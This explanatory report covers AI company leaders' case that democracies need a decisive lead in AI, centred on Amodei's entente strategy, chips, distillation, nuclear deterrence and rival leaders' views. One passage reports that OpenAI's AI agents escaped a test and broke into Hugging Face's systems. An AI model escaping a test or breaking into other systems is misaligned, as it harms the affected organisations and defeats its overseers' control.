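# AI company leaders' case that democracies need a decisive lead in AI

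## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) argue that democracies must stay well ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in developing it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, has made the argument at greatest length. He thinks AI is likely to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power, so it matters a great deal which countries have the best systems first. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition.

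### The companies and their leaders

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data. The best-known American frontier companies are Anthropic, OpenAI under Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX also train large models. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot.

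Amodei began as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014, and worked at Google and then OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (a public benefit corporation). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because the pace of progress there alarmed them. Anthropic now supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. Amodei therefore has first-hand knowledge of the technology and a financial stake in what governments decide about it.

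### What "powerful AI" means

Most of Amodei's claims concern "powerful AI", which the 2024 essay defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as using the internet, ordering materials or directing an experiment. It can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment.

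The last part of the definition is that the computers used to train the model can then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate. Amodei summarizes the whole definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei dislikes the more common term AGI, for artificial general intelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard while running slowly and in small numbers. Amodei's definition excludes this case, and the military argument depends heavily on the exclusion, because having millions of brilliant advisers would put a state in a very different position from having one.

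Amodei acknowledges that it is uncertain when such AI will arrive. In October 2024, the earliest date suggested was 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considered it likely if existing trends held for another year or two. The earliest date had moved back by about a year in twenty months.

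### What a lead is, and what it rests on

A lead is the amount of time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's. If a Chinese company releases a model in September that matches an American one from March, the American lead is six months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put the current lead at at least several months and described how the US and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, who speaks for Anthropic on national security, estimated the lead at six to nine months, or perhaps 18 if Chinese developers stopped copying American models.

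A single number of this kind is an incomplete measure of a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much, and for how long. The gap in ability that a six-month lead represents depends on the pace of progress, so it could be trivial in a slow period and very large in a fast one. A country can also trail in its best model while putting AI to wider use, and Anthropic warns that China could overcome a deficit in model intelligence through faster adoption.

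The main input to a lead is compute, the chips and computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. For more than a decade, models have improved predictably as developers applied more compute and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Compute also limits how many copies of a trained model can run at once. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that advanced chips and the tools for making them are the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

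The US and its allies try to keep that gap open with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, chiefly to China. The US tightened them considerably under President Biden. China still gets access to controlled chips in at least two ways. Smugglers carry them into the country, and Chinese companies rent time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. American law permits the renting because it covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use.

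China can also narrow the gap without more chips, through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions until it reproduces some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models. American companies object when competitors do it to theirs without permission, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so. Distillation matters to the argument because it makes the size of a lead depend partly on how openly the leader sells its product.

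A lead could also grow by itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this had begun across the industry and had sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026. If one country reaches this stage six months before another, its improved AI will be working on the next generation while the other still relies mainly on human researchers. The gap may then widen, and Amodei fears a "runaway advantage" that nobody could close. That outcome depends on the gains continuing to build on each other. If research runs into limits that better AI cannot remove, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, the follower has a chance to catch up.

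Amodei has since grown warier of letting AI improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### Attack, defence and nuclear weapons

Whether a lead in AI brings military power depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier at a given level of technology and spending. A country that is somewhat behind can hold out against one that is ahead if defence is easier, but a small advantage can be enough to do great harm if attack is easier. The balance varies by field. Amodei thinks biology favours the attacker, because a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccination takes the organised effort of very many people. In computer security, he sees at least some hope that defenders who invest enough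 will keep up.

Even a country that would lose a war can deter its enemy from starting one by threatening nuclear retaliation. This deterrent works only if enough weapons, and the command system that carries the order to fire, would survive an attack. Nuclear states therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks, and build satellites and radars to warn of an attack in time to respond. An attack that removes a rival's ability to retaliate is called a disarming first strike.

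Such a strike would need a very high success rate. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average, five weapons would survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. For even odds of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3% per weapon. Missile defences might stop a few surviving weapons, but the attacker could lose whole cities if those defences failed.

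The calculation assumes that each weapon survives or is lost independently of the others. New technology could matter most by making that assumption false. A method that detects one submarine might detect the entire fleet, and a single break in the command system could prevent undamaged weapons from being launched. Amodei raised similar worries about powerful AI in January 2026.

### Five strengths of claim

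Statements about AI and military power can sound alike but mean very different things. The scale below sorts them by strength. Each level includes an invented sentence about two rival navies, "ours" and "theirs", and the premises that sentence adds.

1. AI improves a country's defence. "AI finds the flaws in our navy's software, so we can fix them before an intruder gets in." The speaker needs only the premise that AI does useful defensive work. Both navies could say this truthfully on the same day.

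2. A lead in AI gives military superiority. "Because our models are a year ahead, our navy would beat theirs." Now the speaker must assume that better models turn into better weapons and plans before the year is out. The speaker also assumes that the other side cannot compensate with more ships, more factories or more experienced crews.

3. A lead gives superiority that others cannot defend against. "Because our models are a year ahead, nothing they could build or buy would stop our navy." This rules out every countermeasure, including cheap ones and ones that nobody has thought of yet, for as long as the lead lasts. Superiority of this size is a decisive advantage.

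4. A lead could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. "Our models could find all their missile submarines and cut off the order to fire." A navy might command the surface of every ocean and still be unable to do this, and a country with no hope of stopping an invasion could still threaten the invader's cities. The speaker therefore needs premises about how submarines can be detected and how one particular command system works. The method must also be almost perfectly reliable, though no one can rehearse it against the real target.

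5. The leading side should use that ability first. "We should destroy their submarines now, before they catch up." No evidence about what AI can do is enough to support this sentence. It requires the judgement that attacking would turn out better than waiting, and the moral judgement that such an attack is permissible at all.

A claim's strength is separate from the speaker's confidence in it. Someone can mention the loss of the nuclear deterrent as a possibility worth guarding against without predicting it. It also matters whose ability the speaker means. A warning that an authoritarian state might disable a democracy's deterrent is as strong a claim as a boast that a democracy could disable other states' deterrents, but the two lead to quite different policies.

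### The main statements, July 2024 to November 2026

The emphasis of these documents changed in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman then said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown that was meant to preserve the American lead. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

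- July 2024: Altman, article in The Washington Post. A democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Defines powerful AI and proposes the entente strategy.
- January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Defends chip controls after a Chinese company's success.
- February 2025: Hassabis and James Manyika, Google blog post. Democracies should lead in AI development.
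- March 2025: Anthropic, submission to the White House. Recommends stronger export controls, among other measures.
- March 2025: OpenAI, submission to the White House. Recommends policies to keep American AI ahead of China's.
- 2 December 2025: Chhabra, Senate testimony for Anthropic. Access to chips could decide whether China closes the gap.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Sets out the risks of powerful AI, including conquest by an autocracy.
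- 14 May 2026: Anthropic, *2028*. Contrasts a commanding American lead with a neck-and-neck race.
- 10 June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Calls for a coalition that shares chips internally and denies them to adversaries.
- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter whose signatories, Notebookcheck reported, included Amodei and more than 1,290 AI company employees. Asks the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary.
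- Early September 2026: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Willison (2026). The best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is defence against other AI.
- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Proposes slower progress, coordinated first among democracies and then globally.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Outlines legislation to govern the pace of AI and reaffirms export controls.

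## What is the entente strategy, and how is it meant to work?

The entente strategy takes up only two paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, in a section on peace and governance. In the earlier sections on disease, mental health and poverty, Amodei expects AI to help almost by its nature. He sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and it will probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats already rely on. Democracies would therefore have to bring about a good outcome deliberately. He wants them to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives so that they can keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and prevent human rights abuses inside those states. The second aim goes beyond self-defence, which helps explain why the strategy continues after democracies are safe.

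### The plan of October 2024

The plan begins with widening the democracies' lead in AI. The coalition secures the AI supply chain and builds larger models and more computing capacity as fast as it can. It also slows its adversaries by blocking or delaying their access to chips and chip-making equipment.

The coalition should then have a clear advantage in powerful AI, though Amodei thinks "even just a temporary one" could be enough. It uses this advantage to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. He does not explain at this point how better models become military power. Meanwhile, it offers more and more countries the benefits of powerful AI, which he calls the carrot, in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries run out of partners. Eventually those adversaries would do better to take the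 same bargain, in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid fighting a superior opponent.

The benefits the coalition would offer are enormous by Amodei's own estimates. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. But making these benefits conditional fits awkwardly with the rest of his essay, which describes health and prosperity as part of what we owe to every human being. It is hard to see how a coalition could withhold something it owes to everyone from people whose government declined to support it. Amodei does not say which benefits would be conditional.

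It is also unclear what a rival would have to give up to stop competing. It might end its military AI programmes but keep its own models, or it might have to abandon frontier AI altogether. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes the stricter reading, in which the leading democracies use diplomatic pressure to bring other countries into a non-proliferation regime, perhaps with democratic reform as well. The paper also points out that the holder of a decisive advantage could stop other AI programmes by force. Amodei does not propose this, but a government deciding whether to accept the bargain would have to consider it.

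The strategy also has a slower, non-military side. Amodei suggests democracies could use better AI to counter autocracies' propaganda and to provide information and AI services that those governments cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He thinks these efforts would only put the two sides on equal terms, since the coalition probably would not need propaganda of its own. But an autocrat would very likely see them as an attempt to overthrow the regime, and would be less willing to make a deal with the coalition.

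### Atoms for Peace and the "eternal 1991"

Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme US President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The US helped other countries obtain research reactors, nuclear fuel and training, and those countries promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The programme led to the 1957 founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects the countries that use it.

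Eisenhower and Amodei both proposed exchanging technology for a promise, but Eisenhower asked for restraint in using the technology itself, while Amodei asked for political support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) stays closer to the nuclear model by proposing that a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. An autocracy with good safety rules could qualify under this proposal, but it could hardly sign up to a strategy for promoting democracy.

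Suppliers may have more leverage in AI than they had in nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods covered by the main nuclear export agreement has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But nuclear suppliers could not always control how their exports were used. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the US. A coalition that provided AI over the internet could cut off a member that broke its commitments. If it had shipped the chips instead, it could probably do little to stop the member from using them, much as Canada could do little about the reactor.

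The other comparison is with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved and left the US and its allies without a rival of similar power. An "eternal 1991" would make that advantage last. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested in 1989 that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. Amodei acknowledges that this has not happened, and that trade did not liberalise China as American policymakers had expected.

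It is not obvious what would make the coalition's lead last. Recursive self-improvement could give the coalition a runaway advantage, but in a footnote to the 2024 essay Amodei expected that effect to be smaller than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit progress. The coalition could also use a short period of superiority to get its rivals to accept a bargain that might outlast the lead. That depends on the rivals feeling unable to wait, and a government that expects to catch up in 18 months has a good reason to hold out.

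Amodei presented the strategy as a "current guess" at the best approach. He warned that it would be very difficult and would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, along with "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance incentives and pressure. He also hoped that specialists, including experts in international relations, would write a better version of the whole essay.

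### The RAND paper behind the name

"Entente" is French for an understanding, and historians use it for the agreements that linked Britain with France and Russia before the First World War. In a footnote, Amodei credits the strategy's name to the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute that does a great deal of work for the US government. He writes that the paper "lays out roughly the strategy I describe".

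RAND appears never to have published a paper under that title, so its argument is known only from Amodei's one-line description, and readers cannot check whether it came with conditions that his essay left out. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also attributed the name to Amodei and RAND, and reported that others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

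RAND's later publications do not endorse the entente strategy. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, offer six archetypal strategies as aids to thinking and complain that too few people are working on a comprehensive one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a very different strategy from the entente. They want the US to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and they state that theirs is not a plan for winning the race. Amodei still has a connection with RAND. He thanked Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, among others, for comments on *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

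### What had changed by June 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that a coalition with predominance in AI could defend itself against autocracies, contain them, and limit their use of AI for repression. The defences he listed did not include offering benefits to outsiders, but they did include limits on the democracies themselves. He wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He also wanted an international taboo on the worst abuses, and thought some of them should count as crimes against humanity.

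In June, Amodei described a global coalition with six areas of common work. His proposal again included incentives for countries to join, and it made the limits on democracies a condition of membership. The table compares it with the 2024 plan.

| Element | October 2024 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | Secure the supply chain and obstruct adversaries' access | Members share freely with each other and deny supplies to adversaries | Same aim, with sharing spelled out |
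| Speed | Scale quickly | No such step; members coordinate rules on AI's risks | Gone |
| Military aim | "Robust military superiority" | Mutual defence, with enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and manufacturing for the group, and shared intelligence | Milder |
| Benefits | For countries that support the coalition | For members, through trade, compatible drug approvals and help for developing countries | Same aim, more detail |
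| Entry condition | Support for a strategy to promote democracy | Rejection of AI-powered repression, with safeguards at home | Different |
| Jobs | Nothing | Members coordinate their response to unemployment caused by AI | New |
| Sovereignty | Nothing | Each country keeps full authority over its own affairs | New |
| Final goal | Isolate adversaries until they take the bargain | Admit the whole world if possible; otherwise contain and outcompete repressive regimes | More open |

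The most important change is the entry condition, which in 2024 was support for what the coalition did abroad and in the later version is restraint in what a country's own government does at home. Amodei's safeguards include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and rules making such weapons accountable to courts and legislatures. He would also stop governments from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and would give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. He presented these as reforms that American law still needs, so by that standard the US would not yet qualify for the coalition.

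The coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Amodei does not list elections among those standards. An undemocratic government that had renounced AI-powered repression might therefore get in. He does not say who would judge whether it had done so, or whether a member could be expelled.

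The military aim is milder mainly in its wording. Amodei still thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and a coalition that denied chips to its adversaries would be trying to create such a gap. So The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the scheme as like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. That description fits the supply-chain policy well but leaves out the open invitation to join, which is a change from 2024, at least on paper.

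The phrase "scale quickly" disappeared in June, and by September Amodei was proposing nearly the opposite. The last of the three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* is for democratic governments to coordinate the pace of AI with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with serious attention to verifying compliance. Under the entente strategy, adversaries come to terms after they have fallen behind, but a coordinated slowdown would need their agreement while they are still competing. A country that cannot buy the best chips may suspect that the slowdown would lock in its disadvantage.

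### A country decides whether to join

No coalition of this kind exists yet. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led one at a private lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada welcomed the idea, but the leaders made no binding commitments.

The US government does have a looser grouping, Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). By August, American officials had drafted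 a letter telling 35 governments that they could not belong to both, a warning also reported in *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Kazakhstan is a useful test of Amodei's design because it has minerals the coalition would want and long borders with both Russia and China. Suppose a coalition on the June 2026 model invites Kazakhstan to join.

At first the coalition has little to offer. American companies already sell access to their models in most countries, and a hospital or tax office would barely notice a lead of a few months. By joining, Kazakhstan would get a more reliable supply of chips and committed buyers for its minerals. It would also lose its place in China's organisation and risk its trade with China, though it could keep using Chinese open-weight models. Its best option at this stage is to belong to both groups, as it does now, and the American letter is meant to remove that option.

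The economic stakes rise once the coalition has a clear lead. Half of the growth in Amodei's dream scenario comes from AI-guided economic policy, and the other half from new technology that spreads through ordinary trade. Suppose a member gets both and grows by 20% a year, while an outsider gets only the technology and grows by 10%. Suppose also that Kazakhstan joins and immediately loses 15% of its output to Chinese retaliation. It would catch up with where it would have been outside the coalition in just under two years, and after five years its economy would be about 31% larger than if it had stayed out. If members grew by 5% and outsiders by 3%, catching up would take about eight and a half years, which is further ahead than most governments plan. The offer of economic benefits is therefore persuasive if AI's benefits are very large and the coalition can keep a good part of them from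 outsiders.

When the coalition also has military superiority, its protection becomes more valuable but more dangerous to seek, because Russia or China could punish Kazakhstan before help arrived. Amodei wants members to defend each other with AI, but he does not specify what they would have to do if one of them were attacked. Kazakhstan could therefore make enemies of its neighbours without knowing how much protection it had received in return.

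In the Kazakhstan example, the gains and losses would fall on different people. Better medicine and higher incomes would mostly benefit the population, while the rulers would have to give up AI surveillance and accept outside checks on their autonomous weapons. Kazakhstan is not a democracy, and its rulers may prefer a poorer country they are sure of governing. The 2024 terms would have suited them even less, since they would have had to support promoting democracy, which could remove them from office.

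If Kazakhstan waits until nearly everyone else has joined, the coalition will have other sources of minerals and Kazakhstan will have less to bargain with. Staying out would then mean doing without the best AI and facing a much stronger bloc. Joining would mean depending on suppliers who could cut it off in a dispute, which worries even close American allies. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers European scepticism about dependence on the US a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. Giambertoni supports limits on what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, can sell to China, but notes that they put pressure on revenue that funds research benefiting American AI hardware. The Netherlands can use ASML's importance to negotiate. Kazakhstan's best chance to negotiate is early, while the coalition still needs its minerals, but it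 can't know then whether the coalition will get the lead that would make joining worthwhile.

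## Do the leaders of other AI companies say the same?

The heads of the other large AI companies mostly agree with Amodei that the United States, or democracies in general, should lead in AI. Few say a lead would bring military superiority, and none has proposed seeking that superiority as openly as Amodei did in 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest, in an article published three months before *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he now wants a deal with China.

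The table shows where the other leaders' main statements fall on the five-step scale, which runs from better defence (1) to a call for a disarming first strike (5). "None" means the speaker made no claim about military power.

| Leader | Statement | Main concern | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Washington Post article, July 2024 | Democratic values | 2, weakly |
| Altman | Fortune interview, September 2026 | Balance of power, loss of control over AI | 2, as a fear both countries share |
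| Hassabis and Manyika, Google | Google blog post, February 2025 | Democratic values, national security | 1 |
| Hassabis | Proposal for a standards body, July 2026 | Safety testing | None |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Senate testimony, May 2025 | Economic leadership | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Online post, July 2026 | Individual access to AI | None |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | All-In Summit, September 2026 | Safety testing | None |

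### Altman's article of July 2024

Altman saw only two possible answers to the question of who would control the future of AI. Either the US and its allies would spread the technology and its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). He thought the US was ahead but could easily lose its lead. He named China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Russia, whose president, Vladimir Putin, has said the winner of the AI race will rule the world.

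Most of the harm Altman predicted was political. In an extract published by OODA Loop (2024), he warned that authoritarian governments would keep AI's medical and educational benefits to themselves, force foreign companies to share user data, and find new ways to spy on their own citizens. His only military prediction was that these governments might create "next-generation cyberweapons" to use against other countries. This is a modest level 2 claim, because Altman did not say such weapons would win a war. Putin's remark would be level 3 if Altman had made it himself, but he quoted it as evidence of what America's rivals want.

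Altman's proposal had a lot in common with the entente strategy. He called for a US-led coalition that would protect its lead with better security, build many more data centres and power plants, and set rules for export controls and foreign investment. He also wanted new institutions to set global norms for AI. One of his models was ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's system of names and addresses with the participation of governments, companies and technical experts.

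Others had proposed a democratic coalition with a protected lead before Amodei wrote about it. He mainly added the military "stick" and the plan to isolate adversaries until they accepted a bargain.

### How Altman's position has changed

After the 2024 presidential election, Altman still spoke of AI mainly as a national contest and supported the incoming president on those terms, as Pringle (2024) reported in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*. He was worried about China, but by August 2025 he had come to doubt export controls, one of the main tools for winning that contest. His instinct was that they do not work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won’t hold back*. He thought China could probably outpace the US in building the capacity to run models. Since research and products also mattered, he did not expect a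 simple answer to which country was ahead.

OpenAI released open-weight models that same month. According to R&D World, Altman told reporters that without them, the world would have been built mostly on Chinese models. He was describing a contest over whose models people use, which a country could win without having the most capable model.

Altman's most important change came in September 2026, when he told Fortune that Presidents Trump and Xi would deserve a shared Nobel Peace Prize for agreeing on common standards and testing for AI. He said both countries feared "a big imbalance of power" if one reached superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before the other (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). This is a level 2 claim because he did not say that the weaker country would be defenceless. He added that neither country should risk losing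 control of AI to beat the other.

Under Altman's proposed deal, both countries or an international body would check that neither country was "running away" with the technology. This conflicts with the entente strategy, in which democracies first gain a clear advantage and then negotiate from it. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarises his view as cooperating on safety rules while still competing for technological leadership.

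He also said the agreement should be easy and could fit on one page. But the difficulty is trust, and a short text does little to create it. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) notes that the two governments had held no official talks on AI since 2024. American officials had wanted at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit in late September, but AI became one item in a meeting about trade and other issues.

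In October, Altman told Politico that he wanted the US to have the strongest models, the most computing power and the soundest rules, but did not want only Americans to benefit. In Huxiu's condensed Chinese version of the interview, *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he also dismisses much of the thinking behind chip controls as a relic of the Cold War. He argues that officials treat chips like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, although a developer can train a model in one country and send the finished file to another over the internet. This is a good objection to relying on controls over where companies train models, but a weaker one to controls on running them, because a country that receives the file still needs chips, or rented access to them, to run millions of copies.

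Later that month, The Information reported on a staff meeting at which Altman had described three ways to govern superintelligence. According to Huxiu's retelling, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), he preferred an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other two options were for the leading AI companies to merge, or for one company to get so far ahead that it could stop the others from continuing. Altman firmly rejected the last option, which would give a decisive lead to a company instead of a country. Yet he also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while everyone waited for an agreement. Amodei's argument about countries has the same difficulty, because each competitor can favour restraint and still refuse to slow down first.

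### Google: democratic leadership and international cooperation

In February 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They called on companies and governments with these values to build AI that protects people, promotes global growth and supports national security. They described a global competition for AI leadership but did not name China in that passage. Their claim is level 1, because supporting national security does not require superiority over anyone.

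The post also introduced new AI principles for Google that dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis defended the change in an interview that month, saying Western democratic values were under threat and Google had a duty to help where it could. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reports that he had in mind defences against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. He hoped research could push defence "asymmetrically ahead" of offence. He was describing a lead for defenders everywhere over attackers, which could benefit both democracies and autocracies. He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

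Hassabis has put more weight on international cooperation than Amodei did in 2024. He told Axios (2025) that the effort to manage AI that matches or exceeds human ability "has to be international", since otherwise nations would compete. He had no specific plan to achieve this. At the G7 lunch in June 2026, he joined Amodei in calling for a US-led coalition, which is the closest he has come to the entente strategy.

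His next proposal was mostly domestic. In July 2026 he suggested an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the US government, to test the most capable models before release. In September, Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) listed him with Amodei and Altman among the leaders calling for slower development. None of these positions depends on a claim that a lead in AI wins wars.

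### Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the race with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He was arguing for selling American AI abroad. His argument is closer to Altman's explanation for releasing open models than to the entente strategy, although Amodei also wants other countries to use the coalition's AI.

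Mark Zuckerberg worries about a different kind of dominance, by a few companies and governments. On 28 July 2026 he argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect people from that future. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) groups him with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, among those who fear that concentrated control would weaken America. Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but he would give the coalition a large advantage and then restrain it by law, while Zuckerberg would spread the technology widely enough that no one gained such an advantage.

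Speaking by video at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in mid-September 2026, Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, proposed that the top American and Chinese companies evaluate the safety of each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Eastmoney's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026) reports that he considered Chinese participation indispensable. Such testing would require companies to give foreign rivals some access to unreleased products, which would be hard to combine with Amodei's efforts to prevent distillation.

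### Chips and open models

Frontier Voices' *Geopolitics*, an undated guide to AI leaders' opinions, describes the leaders as "broadly aligned" on competition with China and reports that they agree on export controls. They do share the general aim of American leadership, but Altman's views on chips since August 2025 don't fit the guide's description, and the leaders have also split over open-weight models.

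In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance. Huang then gathered support for an open letter in favour of open weights, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. Forlini (2026) noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that their position would also keep Chinese models on the American market. According to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic was the only frontier company that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. Altman argued at the time that people who give up freedom for security suffer in the long run.

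Amodei replied that he was not asking for a ban. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian states, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

The disagreement matters to the case for a lead because an open-weight model gives its developer's country no lasting advantage in capability. A Chinese laboratory can run an American open model on the day of its release. The US gains influence as foreign businesses come to depend on American technology. A government that believes a lead can decide wars should worry about the open release of its country's best models, while one that mainly wants customers and allies may welcome it. OpenAI can support both aims for now by releasing some models openly and keeping its best ones closed.

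Altman has also accused some people in San Francisco of wanting a single laboratory to control AI and hand out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. The accusation also doesn't fit the entente strategy well, since Amodei wants a coalition of countries to hold the lead.

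Some people at OpenAI have used competition with China to argue against regulation. Greg Brockman, its president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes the committee's warning that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman later apologised to staff for the distraction and stopped donating, according to Huxiu. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). The same fear of falling behind has thus supported opposite policies within OpenAI.

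### Is Amodei's view typical?

Amodei's wish for democracies to lead in AI is typical of AI company leaders, but his claims about military power are the strongest of the group. In 2024 he made military superiority an explicit aim (level 2). He has also drawn a comparison with medieval swordsmen (level 3) and raised the loss of a nuclear deterrent as a danger (level 4). Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, is a partial exception. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote while running Scale AI, also discusses threats to nuclear deterrence.

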